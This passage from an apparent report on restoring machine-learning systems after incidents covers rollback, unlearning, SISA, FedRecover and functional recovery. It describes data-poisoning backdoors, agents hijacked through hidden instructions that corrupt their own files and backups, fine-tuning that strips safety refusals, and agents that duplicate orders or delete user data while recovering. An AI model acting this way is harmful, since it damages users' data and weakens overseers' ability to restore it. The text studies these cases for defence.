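A calculation with one weight, w, shows how this happens. Let m be the optimiser's running total of recent gradients, where the gradient g measures how the error on the current examples changes with w. A simple optimiser updates both as follows:

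m′ = 0.9m + g

w′ = w − 0.1m′

Suppose that on day 40 w was 1 and m was 0.1, and that by day 60 the poisoned batches had pushed m to −1. After the rollback, the first clean batch gives g = 0.5.

| What the company restores | w | m | New m′ | New w′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and running total from day 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.941 |
| Weight from day 40, running total left from day 60 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | 1.04 |

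The two filters start with the same weight w and receive the same clean data, but they adjust w in opposite directions. In the second filter, the leftover total outweighs the new evidence and pushes w in the same direction as the attack did.

The leftover fades by a tenth at each step. If the filter takes 100 steps a night, almost nothing remains by morning, although w may need longer to return. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps a running average of squared gradients. This average typically fades by only a thousandth per step, so at 100 steps a night it takes about a week to halve. Adam divides its updates by the square root of this average, so if the attack inflated it, the restored filter would learn too slowly for days.

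The state to restore includes more than the model's weights. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) lists the weights, two running averages, accumulated gradients, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data, and requires all of them to come from the same point in training. *ZOCheck* (2026), a method for saving a model during fine-tuning, also includes the step counter and the position in its log of updates. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) defines rollback as restoring the weights and optimiser values together, so that an update its controller has rejected can't influence later steps.

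Some systems can return to an earlier state without a snapshot. *SWIFT* (2023) deals with a machine that fails halfway through an update, leaving only some weights changed. The surviving machines run the update backwards, using w = w′ + 0.1m′ in the notation above, and restore the running total. They recover the old values apart from small rounding errors. But this method reverses only one interrupted update, and the payments company would have to reverse twenty nights of updates.

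Mismatched optimiser values may do little harm. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined weights from two separately trained small networks, then continued training with optimiser values that were either new or taken from one of the originals. The main findings held in all three cases, though in one arithmetic task a gap between two groups of networks was 0.34 with new values and 0.25 with transplanted ones. The experiments were about how networks come to generalise, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoned filters. If the company has no optimiser values from day 40, it would probably do better to start with new ones than to keep last night's, which the poison helped to produce.

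### A test on agents' own files

The best direct evidence for rollback comes from agents that run on a user's own computer. These agents keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files that they have permission to change. An attacker who takes control of an agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a document it reads, can change those files too. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how well an operating system can prevent, detect and reverse such changes, using a lightweight version of the agent OpenClaw on Linux.

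Each recovery trial began with a snapshot taken after a session, followed by one legitimate update, corruption of the agent's files, and restoration of the snapshot. Some backups were stored under a separate account that the agent couldn't touch, and others under the agent's own account. The attack also varied, and in half of the combinations it deleted every backup it could reach.

| Where the backups were | Attack corrupts files | Attack also destroys reachable backups |
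|---|---|---|
| Protected account | Restored | Restored |
| Agent's own account | Restored | Not restored |

Chen and colleagues then tried eight attacks against the protected backups only, covering memory, instructions and settings, and several ways of damaging a file. Each time, the restored files were byte-for-byte identical to the originals and the agent passed a separate health check. They did not repeat these attacks with unprotected backups, but the table shows that those backups survive only if the attacker does not tamper with them. An agent should therefore have no access to its own backups.

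Every successful restore in the table also removed one legitimate update. The researchers had put in exactly one, so this number doesn't show how much a restore would lose in ordinary use. To estimate that loss, they counted the changes in 236 sessions without attacks. The median session changed one of the agent's stored objects, such as its main memory file, and no session changed more than three. The average ranged from 0.15 objects per session for coding to 2.09 for operations work, in which the agent often configures itself. Going back one session would therefore lose little. Chen and colleagues do not multiply these figures to estimate losses over longer periods, because several sessions may change the same file.

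They also knew which snapshot was good. An operator must first detect the attack and then work out which snapshot to trust, and the study's detectors were much less reliable than its backups. A tool that checks files for changes flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but it also flagged 32 of 60 harmless sessions, including every one in which the agent had updated its own files. The two most selective detectors flagged only 3 harmless sessions, but they could assess only 23 of the attacks and detected at most 15.

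### What a rollback costs the payments company

Slow detection makes a rollback more expensive. Each day that the attack goes unnoticed adds 9,900 legitimate examples to those the company will discard. Infrequent snapshots add to the loss as well, because the last clean one may date from several days before the attack. If D is the number of days from the start of the attack to its detection, and G is the number of clean days between the last good snapshot and the attack, then

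legitimate examples lost = 9,900 × D + 10,000 × G

With nightly snapshots, G is always zero. With weekly snapshots, it ranges from zero to six, and averages three if the attack is equally likely to start on any day of the week. In the table, the attack starts on day 41 and the fraudsters send 100 poisoned examples a day until the company notices.

| Snapshots | Last clean one | Noticed on day 43 | Noticed on day 60 | Noticed on day 100 |
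|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | Day 40 | 29,700 | 198,000 | 594,000 |
| Every 7 days | Day 35 | 79,700 | 248,000 | 644,000 |
| Every 30 days | Day 30 | 129,700 | 298,000 | 694,000 |

If the company notices the attack within three days, it loses more than four times as much with monthly snapshots as with nightly ones. If it takes sixty days to notice, it loses only 17% more with monthly snapshots. Saving more often therefore helps mainly companies that detect attacks quickly.

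How long the company keeps its snapshots can matter more than how often it takes them. If it kept only the last fourteen nightly copies, the oldest at the end of day 60 would be from day 47, and the company would have no clean state to return to. Eight weekly copies would take less space and reach back to day 7.

Judging whether a rollback is worthwhile requires estimating its cost in money as well as counting the lost examples. Suppose that each day brings ten payments with the fraudsters' merchant code, all of which the poisoned filter approves, and 100 other fraudulent payments, of which it catches 95. Each missed payment costs $100. If the day-40 filter catches all ten of the first kind but only 92 of the others, the rollback saves $1,000 a day and costs $300 a day. It stops being worthwhile if the old filter catches fewer than 85 of the others. The fraudsters could lower that threshold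 overnight by sending more payments through the backdoor, which is a reason to close it quickly, even with a somewhat outdated filter.

A rollback doesn't bring back the money already lost, but the company may be able to recover the lost learning, because the 198,000 legitimate examples are still in quarantine. Once the company has separated them from the poisoned ones, the filter can learn from them again.

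## The case for the state the system would have reached without the incident

Under the clean-history target, recovery should remove only the incident's influence and keep the legitimate learning that a rollback discards. A fraud filter that met this target would have learned from the holiday season that began on day 45, and it would treat the fraudsters' merchant code as if they had never sent a false label. It would also keep any faults it had before the attack, because the attack didn't cause them.

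### Rewind, repair, replay

Operators of ordinary software have wanted the same thing. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email system whose operator could undo a mistake without losing the mail that arrived afterwards. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly and it discards good messages for two days. Restoring the last backup from before the mistake brings back the old settings but loses two days of everyone's mail. With Brown and Patterson's tool, the operator rewinds the whole system to a snapshot from before the mistake, repairs the settings, and replays the users' requests and incoming mail from those two days.

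The replay works because a separate program between the users and the mail server logs each request before the server processes it. The log contains what people asked for ("delete this message"), regardless of what the faulty server did. Copying back the server's own results would have restored the damage too.

In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took just under ten minutes, most of it spent copying files. Replay ran at 8.8 requests a second, while new requests arrived at up to 6.7 a second, so the system could catch up, though slowly. Brown and Patterson estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk would hold three weeks of log for that many users. They left tests with human operators for future work.

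For the fraud filter, rewinding means loading the full day-40 state, including the optimiser values. Repairing means blocking the fraudsters' route into the data and deleting their 2,000 examples. The company then replays the twenty nightly updates in order, each on that day's 9,900 legitimate examples. If each update takes an hour, the replay takes twenty hours, and the day-40 filter can screen payments in the meantime.

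The company can do this only if it kept the original payments and the banks' later confirmations of which ones were fraudulent. Labels that the filter suggested are suspect, because the filter was poisoned from day 42. The company also has to know which examples are bad, because the replay will train the filter on any left in the data.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning researchers have worked out what "as if it had never learned this" should mean. Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early work was about privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data after a model has trained on it.

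*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) requires exact unlearning, which means that training on some data and then unlearning it should produce the same distribution of models as never having trained on it.

The definition refers to a distribution because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, and processors working in parallel may finish in a different order each time. If the company replayed the same twenty days twice, it would probably get two filters with different weights, both free of poison, so there is no single correct set of weights for a repaired filter to match. Reusing the original random numbers wouldn't fix this, because deleting 100 examples from a day's data changes how the remaining examples are grouped during training.

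The company therefore can't prove that a repaired filter is clean by comparing its weights with a reference copy. Bourtoule and colleagues rely on the repair procedure instead. If the company went back to a clean state and trained only on legitimate data, the resulting filter is one that clean training could have produced.

Many unlearning methods are faster than retraining but only come close to its results. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out a widely used definition of "close", which dates from 2021 and borrows from differential privacy, a way of limiting how much a published result can reveal about any one person. With the deleted data written as F, an unlearning method U meets the definition if, for every set of possible weights R,

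Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

| Symbol | Meaning | For the fraud filter |
|---|---|---|
| D | All the training data | Every example, good and bad |
| F | The data to remove | The 2,000 poisoned examples |
| D∖F | D without F | The legitimate examples |
| A | The training procedure, including its randomness | The company's training code |
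| A(D) | The model trained on everything | The poisoned filter |
| U | The unlearning method, which starts from A(D) | The proposed repair |
| R | Any set of possible weights | For example, all weights that approve a certain payment |
| Pr[… ∈ R] | The probability that the resulting weights fall in R | How often, over many runs, the filter approves that payment |
| ε (epsilon) | How far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio | 0 allows no difference in ratio |
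| δ (delta) | A small extra difference allowed on top | 0.001 allows a tenth of a percentage point |

The first line limits how much more often the repaired model can have any property than a retrained one would, and the second limits how much less often. Suppose that 2% of retrained filters would approve a certain payment with the fraudsters' merchant code. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, between 1.7% and 2.3% of repaired filters must approve it. With ε = 3, the upper limit rises to about 40%, so a supplier's promise of "approximate unlearning" guarantees very little unless the supplier specifies ε and δ.

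Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the only known way to achieve this for non-convex models, such as neural networks, is to retrain all or part of the model.

The definition also depends on the retraining procedure used for comparison. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) requires closeness to "a suitable retraining procedure". For the filter, that procedure is the series of nightly updates from day 40, since that is how it would have learned without the incident. Training a new filter on sixty days of legitimate examples shuffled together would also remove the poison, but the new filter might give less weight to recent fraud.

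Exact unlearning doesn't require the model to get the deleted examples wrong. As Triantafillou and colleagues explain, a model that wasn't trained on an example may still predict its label correctly from similar ones. A clean filter might approve some of the fraudsters' payments, for instance small ones from a regular customer's card, and a properly unlearned filter should approve them too. An example's influence is how much more often models give its label when trained with it than without it. If 98% of filters trained with a poisoned payment approve it and 3% of those trained without it do, its influence is 95 percentage points, and the repair should remove only that influence. The company may prefer a filter that blocks the merchant code outright, but that would be a changed-state target.

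Bourtoule and colleagues didn't design their method for poisoning. They considered its guarantee far stricter than poisoning requires, because undoing the loss of accuracy would be enough. Overall accuracy is too weak a test for a backdoor, but their argument has some merit. The company needs a filter without the backdoor, and it may not care whether every other property of the weights is exactly as likely as it would have been without the incident.

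### Sharded training

Full retraining can be slow and expensive, so Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce how much must be repeated. It has to be in place before the incident. The company splits the training data into equal parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' votes on every payment. An example can influence only the model trained on its own shard, so the company can delete it by retraining only that model.

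Suppose the filter's training data are all 600,000 examples from days 1 to 60, split into 20 shards of 30,000, with a separate model trained on each shard. If all 2,000 poisoned examples are in one shard, the company retrains only that shard's model, on the remaining 28,000 examples. This takes about one twentieth of the work of retraining on all 598,000 clean examples. Until the retraining is done, the 19 clean models can outvote the poisoned one.

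If the poisoned examples are scattered at random, each shard gets about 100 of them. The chance that a given shard escapes all 2,000 is 0.95^2000, which is effectively zero, so the company has to retrain every model. For N examples, S shards and K randomly scattered deletions handled together, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

| Scattered examples to delete | Expected retraining | Share of full retraining |
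|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,999 | 5% |
| 5 | 135,726 | 23% |
| 20 | 384,888 | 64% |
| 60 | 572,298 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 598,000 | 100% |

The saving from sharding is almost gone after 60 deletions. Bourtoule and colleagues found the same limit in experiments, where sharding stopped helping once there were more than about three times as many deletions as shards.

A company can improve its chances of having to retrain only a few models by choosing what goes into each shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data of people who are likely to ask for deletion. To limit poisoning, the company could keep all the examples from one merchant or data supplier in the same shard, so that an attacker with access to a single source reaches only one model. An attacker with accounts at many merchants could still reach every model.

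Slicing further reduces retraining within each shard. The company adds the shard's data in stages and saves the model before each stage, so retraining can start from the last save before the bad data. The filter's nightly snapshots already serve this purpose. Slicing alone makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast for one deletion at a random place in the data, but it helps more when all the bad data came late, as in days 41 to 60.

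Sharding can make the system less accurate, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each:

| Task | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photos of house numbers (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
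| Photos in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

In the ImageNet figure, an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the model's top five. The accuracy loss is much smaller when each model starts from a model already trained on public data. In one such test, with ten shards and 100 photo categories, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point. The starting model must be clean, because all the shards share it.

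### FedRecover

The payments company has all its training data in one place. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, each device computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates into the next model. An attacker who controls some of the devices can poison the model by sending harmful updates.

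Once the server has identified the malicious devices, it could start again with the others, but each of them would have to repeat the whole training. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this work by having the server estimate their updates. During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every device's update from each round. After the attack, it removes the malicious devices and restarts the training.

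The server can't simply reuse the honest devices' stored updates, because they were responses to a poisoned model. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the resulting models did little better than random guessing. FedRecover therefore corrects each one:

estimated update = stored update + H × (replayed model − original model)

H describes how the device's update changes as the model changes.

An invented example with a single weight w shows why the correction matters. The value w = 2 fits one phone's data best, so the phone sends the update w − 2, and the server subtracts a fraction of that update from w. In the original training, the poisoned model had w = 5, so the phone sent 3, which lowered w. In the replay, w is 1, so reusing the 3 would push w further below 2. Here H is 1, and the formula gives 3 + 1 × (1 − 5) = −1, which correctly raises w.

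In a real network, H is a huge table of numbers that also varies with the weights. FedRecover approximates its effect from how each device's recent exact updates changed with the model. To keep errors from building up, the server requests exact updates from the devices in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests them when an estimate looks abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests come to about 220, or 11% of the work of full retraining.

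In one experiment, 40 of 100 devices planted a backdoor in a model that reads handwritten digits, and the backdoor worked every time. FedRecover cut the backdoor's success rate to 1%, and the recovered model misread 7% of ordinary test images. Retraining from scratch gave the same figures, but FedRecover saved the devices 88% of the work on average. FedRecover's results were similar to those of retraining across four datasets, two kinds of attack and three ways of combining updates.

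FedRecover also stayed close to retraining in most tests where the server had missed some malicious devices. This offers only limited reassurance, because the missed devices would also take part in retraining and could attack again.

The experiments used small networks. Cao and colleagues prove that FedRecover stays close to retraining only for models whose error has a single bowl-shaped minimum, and they acknowledge that neural networks may not meet this condition. Storage also limits the method, since they estimate that a small image model trained on a million devices, each taking part in 100 rounds, would need about 100 terabytes. Storage grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a model a thousand times larger would need about 100,000 terabytes.

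### The data that never arrived

The definitions of unlearning, SISA and FedRecover all treat the legitimate data as fixed. They remove F from D and assume the model would have learned from the rest even without the incident. This is reasonable for a collection of photos, but a fraud filter influences the data it later receives. If it blocks a payment, the company may never find out whether the payment was honest, and fraudsters try more of whatever gets through.

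Suppose fraudsters normally attempt 40 gift-card frauds a day. Word of the backdoor spreads, many of them switch to the unusual merchant code, and gift-card fraud falls to 10 a day for fifteen days. The company's log for those days contains 150 gift-card frauds instead of 600. All 150 are labelled correctly and the replay uses every one, but the replayed filter still learns from only a quarter as many gift-card frauds as it would have without the attack. Once the company closes the backdoor, the fraudsters are likely to go back to gift cards.

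Nobody can add the other 450 examples to the log, because those payments never took place. The company therefore can't compute or check the strict version of the clean-history target, which is the state the filter would have reached without the attack. The loose version is the state its training process would have reached on the legitimate data that did arrive. Even perfect unlearning, with ε and δ at zero, achieves only the loose version.

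Brown and Patterson faced this problem with email. A user may have deleted a message because of what it said. If the repaired server would have shown different text, replaying the deletion could destroy something the user wanted, so their tool cancels the deletion and informs the user. If a sender has already received a final notice that a message failed, the tool doesn't deliver that message during the replay, because the sender may have acted on the notice. The tool doesn't guess what the person would have done in either case. The payments company can't ask thousands of customers and fraudsters to reconsider, so it has to accept some error.

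Replaying the observed data is still often a workable approximation. Most people buy groceries and train tickets whatever the state of the fraud filter, so most of the log would have been the same without the attack. The company can partly check this with another idea from the email tool, which compares what users originally saw with what the repaired system would show them. After replaying each night's update, the company runs the new filter on the next day's logged payments and counts the decisions that differ from the original ones. If 20 in 9,900 differ, few customers would have had a different experience, but if 3,000 differ, the log is a poor guide to what would have happened.

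The company can still learn from payments that the poisoned filter approved and the replayed one would block, because it knows how they turned out. Payments that the poisoned filter blocked and the replayed one would approve are more harmful differences, because their outcomes are missing. Comparing the filters' decisions also can't reveal the drop in gift-card fraud, because there are no records of payments that nobody attempted. If the company runs a separate filter in a country that the fraudsters ignored, the records there may show how gift-card fraud would have developed.

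The approximation gets worse the longer an incident lasts, because each update affects the data for the next one. It is least reliable where most of the training data are reactions to the system's own outputs. After a harmful update to Cursor's coding model, the log would contain programmers' responses to the harmful model's suggestions and none to the suggestions a clean model would have made. At one version every five hours, ten days of undetected damage would affect 48 consecutive versions. An agent that trains on tasks it generated has no outside data to replay, so its operators can only return to the snapshot and let it generate new tasks.

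## The case for restoring acceptable function

A payments company's customer wants her legitimate payments to go through and nobody else to spend her money. If the fraud filter achieves that, she has no reason to care whether the company rolled it back, replayed twenty nights of training or patched the damaged weights. On this view, a system's internal state matters only as a means to the behaviour people depend on, and the company should accept any state that reliably produces that behaviour. The company can aim for this without a clean snapshot, a complete log or an estimate of what would have happened without the fraudsters.

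Official definitions of resilience also tend to emphasize function. NIST, the US standards institute, lists one that requires an information system to maintain essential capabilities under attack, "even if in a degraded or debilitated state". The system must then recover to an "effective operational posture in a time frame consistent with mission needs". Another refers to rapidly recovering "operational capabilities for essential functions". Neither mentions the system's earlier state. The operator has to decide which functions are essential and how well they must work.

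Mario Trapp, who directs a German research institute for safe AI, goes further in Fraunhofer IKS's *The story of resilience, Part 1* (2022). He defines resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". His example is an ant colony that is moved to a new habitat and changes its structure and behaviour because the old ones would no longer work well. Trapp is writing about changes in a system's surroundings, such as those a driverless car meets, so his argument applies more directly to a filter that makes mistakes during the holiday season than to one that somebody has poisoned.

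### Legitimate states

Computer scientists have had an exact version of this idea since *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1974). Edsger Dijkstra was studying networks in which each machine can see only its neighbours, so no machine can check the whole network. In the designs he knew, an error could put the network into a bad state, where it usually stayed forever. He showed how to build networks that always recover from such states.

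The designer specifies which states of the whole system are legitimate. A self-stabilising system reaches a legitimate state from any starting state after a finite number of moves (convergence), and every move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state (closure).

Suppose three machines in a ring share a printer, and each may print only when it is allowed to move. Each machine holds the number 0, 1 or 2. The first may move when its number equals the third's, and it then adds 1, going from 2 back to 0. Each of the others may move when its number differs from that of the machine before it, and it then copies that number. The ring works properly when exactly one machine may move, because two machines then never print at once. Now a fault changes the first machine's number from 2 to 0:

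| | Numbers | Machines that may move |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 2, 2, 1 | Third |
| After the fault | 0, 2, 1 | Second and third |
| If the second then moves | 0, 0, 1 | Third |
| If the third moves instead | 0, 2, 2 | Second |

One move ends the conflict, whichever machine makes it. Neither possible result is 2, 2, 1, the state before the fault, or 2, 2, 2, the state the ring would have reached after one move without the fault. The printer works even though the ring has missed both the earlier-state target and the clean-history target.

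Dijkstra also requires that the ring be able to get from any legitimate state to any other. Nine of the 27 possible states pass this stricter test, including 0, 2, 2 but not 0, 0, 1, which needs one more move to reach 0, 0, 0. He dismissed systems in which every state is legitimate as trivial. A company's recovery target is equally trivial if its limits are so loose that any filter would pass.

*Closure and convergence* (Arora and Gouda, 1993) bases a general definition of fault tolerance on the two properties. While faults continue, the system may leave its legal states but must remain within a larger set of states. Once the faults stop, it must return to the legal ones. For the payments company, the larger set might contain every state in which staff still check all payments above $1,000 by hand, whatever the filter decides. This resembles the "degraded" operation in NIST's definition.

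Dijkstra's rules guarantee that the ring recovers, but the payments company has no such rules for its filter. Its engineers have to achieve convergence themselves by repairing the filter until it passes. Closure is harder, because a filter that passes on Friday evening will learn from a new batch that night and may fail on Saturday. A functional target for a learning system therefore has to cover the updates that follow a repair as well as the repair itself.

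### Walking again after a stroke

People recovering from a stroke often regain a function without their brain returning to its previous state. *Imaging Functional Recovery Following Ischemic Stroke* attributes recovery largely to reorganisation that compensates for lost connections. Regions in the undamaged half of the brain may take over, or signals may reach the spinal cord by another route, though this may not restore the function fully. *Stem Cell Mediation of Functional Recovery after Stroke in the Rat* reports an exception, in which activity returned to the original brain area and none of the eight animals showed lasting reorganisation over six months.

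Stroke researchers distinguish true recovery from compensation. According to *Spasticity, Motor Recovery, and Neural Plasticity after Stroke*, a patient has truly recovered a movement when undamaged brain regions drive the same muscles in the same pattern as before the stroke. A patient who compensates does the task with a different pattern, such as an abnormal gait. Both patients would pass a test that only checked whether they could cross a room.

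One widely used clinical scale defines "good recovery" as resuming normal activities despite minor deficits. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Recovery and/or Compensation following Injury* criticises such definitions for leaving out whether the person is only compensating. It cites two stroke patients who could perform a reaching task, but with abnormal movements.

That criticism doesn't make compensation a bad outcome. Researchers, clinicians and stroke survivors interviewed for *Considerations for developing complex post-stroke upper limb behavioural interventions* considered a full return to earlier function ideal but mostly aspirational with current treatment. Some distinguished compensation that helps reduce the impairment from compensation that hinders that.

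A fraud filter can also compensate by leaving more work to human reviewers, which uses up their spare capacity. A target that counts only the fraud stopped would not measure that loss.

### Choosing among safe end states

Every legitimate state of Dijkstra's ring serves the printer equally well. But people usually prefer some acceptable outcomes to others, and care how the system reaches them. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these preferences in cases where an agent operating a computer by mouse and keyboard had already caused harm.

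In their opening example, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious and uses the computer to attack other machines. The agent could cut the network connection and stop the malicious program, or remove the update and run a virus scan. It could also restore a backup, or wipe the disk, reinstall everything and change all the passwords. Each response might end in a safe state, but they differ in speed, disruption and protection against a repeat.

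Li and colleagues write S_safe for the set of states in which the agent has undone or reduced the harm as far as possible. The agent starts in a harmful state and takes a series of actions. The resulting path, τ, lists every action and every state up to the last one, s_T. The best policy π, meaning the best way of choosing actions, is

π* = arg max E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe

R(τ) is a score for how well people think the agent recovered, and E is the average of that score over the paths the policy may produce. Every path must end safely, and people's preferences decide among the safe ones. Li and colleagues assume that a separate classifier has already labelled each state, so the formula doesn't define "safe".

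The words "as far as possible" allow a state to count as safe even if someone has suffered a permanent loss. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies 695 failures, describes an agent that, while exploring a booking system, removed another member from a waitlist and couldn't restore their place. In 42 of the 695 cases, the people affected had no effective way to repair what had happened.

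To learn what people want from a recovery, Li and colleagues had a language model write 775 scenarios and several recovery plans for each. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers drew eight attributes from the explanations: comprehensiveness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, side harms, communication and respect for the user's choices. Then 230 participants rated 1,130 pairs of plans on each attribute from 1 to 5 and picked the plan they would want in that situation.

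The table converts the study's regression results into changes in the odds that a participant chose a plan, with the other ratings held equal.

| One point more on | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Speed | +29% |
| Focus | +28% |
| Comprehensiveness | −27% |
| Any of the other five | No clear effect |

The result for comprehensiveness is surprising, but it doesn't show that people wanted harm left unrepaired. Among plans rated equally for speed, focus and everything else, a very thorough one may have looked needlessly complicated. Priorities also varied by scenario, with respect for the user's choices counting for more in mental health support and speed counting for more in traffic routing.

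Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, which is plausible, but careless rating would also lower the figure. All the participants lived in the United States, had degrees and could program. They were also imagining the harm, and people who had suffered it might choose differently.

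Li and colleagues then used the preferences to guide an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each task, a second model selected one, and the agent carried it out. They tested two selectors, GPT-4.1 with a description of the eight attributes and a much smaller model trained on the participants' choices. The test, BackBench, has 50 tasks on a virtual desktop, each with a limit of 15 or 50 steps. In one task, the agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel.

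People watched videos of two agents and judged which had recovered better. From these judgements, the researchers estimate that people would prefer the agent with the trained selector to the unaided agent 67% of the time, and the agent with the attribute list 61% of the time. The advantage was clearest in the 15-step tasks. Human preferences may not account for all of the gain, because the unaided agent received no plan, and a randomly chosen plan might have helped it too. The figures only compare agents, so they don't measure how often any agent reached a safe state.

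The process of recovery can cause harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines agents that write code to use simulated shopping, mail and payment services. An agent's code might add an item to a cart, create an address and then fail while placing the order. The agent typically rewrites the code and runs it again, repeating steps that had already worked.

They sampled 200 failures and confirmed that earlier steps had taken effect in 145. They could judge the outcome in 143 of those, and in 30 the agent went on to do harm:

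- In 20 cases it duplicated something, such as an order.
- In 4 it deleted the user's data.
- In 6 it made a wrong new entry, such as an order for the wrong product.

None of the 30 agents had repaired the damage by the end of the run. The rate of harmful recovery was 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%), weighted to represent the whole collection of runs. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that recovery alone caused the harm, since agents also make planning mistakes when nothing has failed. But an operator who checked only whether the agent had finished its task could miss a second order or an emptied cart. Trofimov and Novikov recommend comparing the final state with what the task called for.

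Agents may do better when someone has worked out the remedy beforehand. *AIR* (2026) describes a framework in which users write rules for detecting and remedying particular incidents, and reports remediation success rates above 95% in its own tests.

### Repair by further training

When the damage is in a model's weights, developers usually try to restore acceptable function by training the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. The payments company could train the day-60 filter on correctly labelled payments that carry the fraudsters' merchant code. It would mix in recent ordinary payments so that the filter doesn't get worse at judging other payments. The filter would keep what it learned about the holiday season, and the company wouldn't need a snapshot.

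Retraining can restore acceptable function very quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it for 35 steps on secure code cut the rate of such answers to 0.1% on the main test, and the same number of steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. But at the end of the repair training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Some other bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Both models would have met a target based on the main score, but a company that sells a coding assistant should prefer the one trained on secure code.

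In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model that had refused every harmful request in a test gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of them after training on only 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Ten safety examples were enough to bring that figure back to zero. After training on 5,000 ordinary examples, fifty safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise harmful requests, and that the ordinary training had mainly disturbed the late layers that turn recognition into refusal.

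Such a repair may not last. If 100 ordinary examples can remove a model's refusals, a repaired model that resumes learning from its users could soon lose them again. The repair returns the model to an acceptable state but does not ensure that it stays there, which in Dijkstra's terms is convergence without closure.

Results also depend on the training method. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), further training made most of the damaged models safer but often slightly less useful, and it occasionally made a model less safe. A model may also score well while some damage remains. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a repaired GPT-4o did so but still misbehaved when given a coding prompt.

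### Who decides what is acceptable

NIST's phrase "mission needs" refers to the needs of whoever runs the system, and the payments company's needs can differ from its customers'. The company also has an incentive to call the repaired filter acceptable no matter how well it works, which is a reason to set the acceptable level before an incident and to give the people affected some say in it.

One example scenario that Li and colleagues gave their language model shows how far interests can diverge. An agent has retrained a model that screens job applications so that it overlooks fewer good candidates from under-represented groups. Hiring managers then complain that strong applicants now score far lower. The agent could restore the old model, run both for a day, adjust the new one, have people read the applications, or deploy a different model with no diversity aim. Restoring the old model would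 satisfy the managers quickly, but it would bring back the problem the retraining was meant to fix.

Even when everybody accepts the same overall figure, it can hide a group left worse off. In this invented example, the company allows its filter to block at most 1% of honest payments:

| Customers | Honest payments a day | Blocked before the attack | Blocked after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long card history | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 54 (0.6%) |
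| Short card history | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 40 (4%) |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 94 (0.94%) |

The repaired filter meets the target and looks slightly better than the old one, but it blocks four times as many payments from customers with short card histories.

An average score can hide a lost ability. When Guo and colleagues restored refusals in one version of the Llama model, its scores on two general tests changed by less than a point, but its score on a test of yes-or-no reading questions fell by 10.6 points. The average of the three fell by only 3.6 points.

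An average across hazards can be just as misleading, because training that is safe for one purpose may create a problem elsewhere. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on examples of behaviour that was appropriate in one setting, then tested them in another where the same behaviour was inappropriate. The rate of bad answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, even though a developer who checked each training example separately would have found nothing wrong.

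Defenders of the functional target can reply that it does not have to rely on averages. The company can set a separate limit for each group and each hazard, such as blocking no more than 1.5% of honest payments from any group. The repaired filter in the table would then fail. This is a good reply because it makes the target stricter without requiring any particular weights or history.

However, the company can protect only the groups, and guard against only the hazards, that somebody has thought to list. Figures for small groups are also unreliable, since one blocked payment out of 50 is already 2%.

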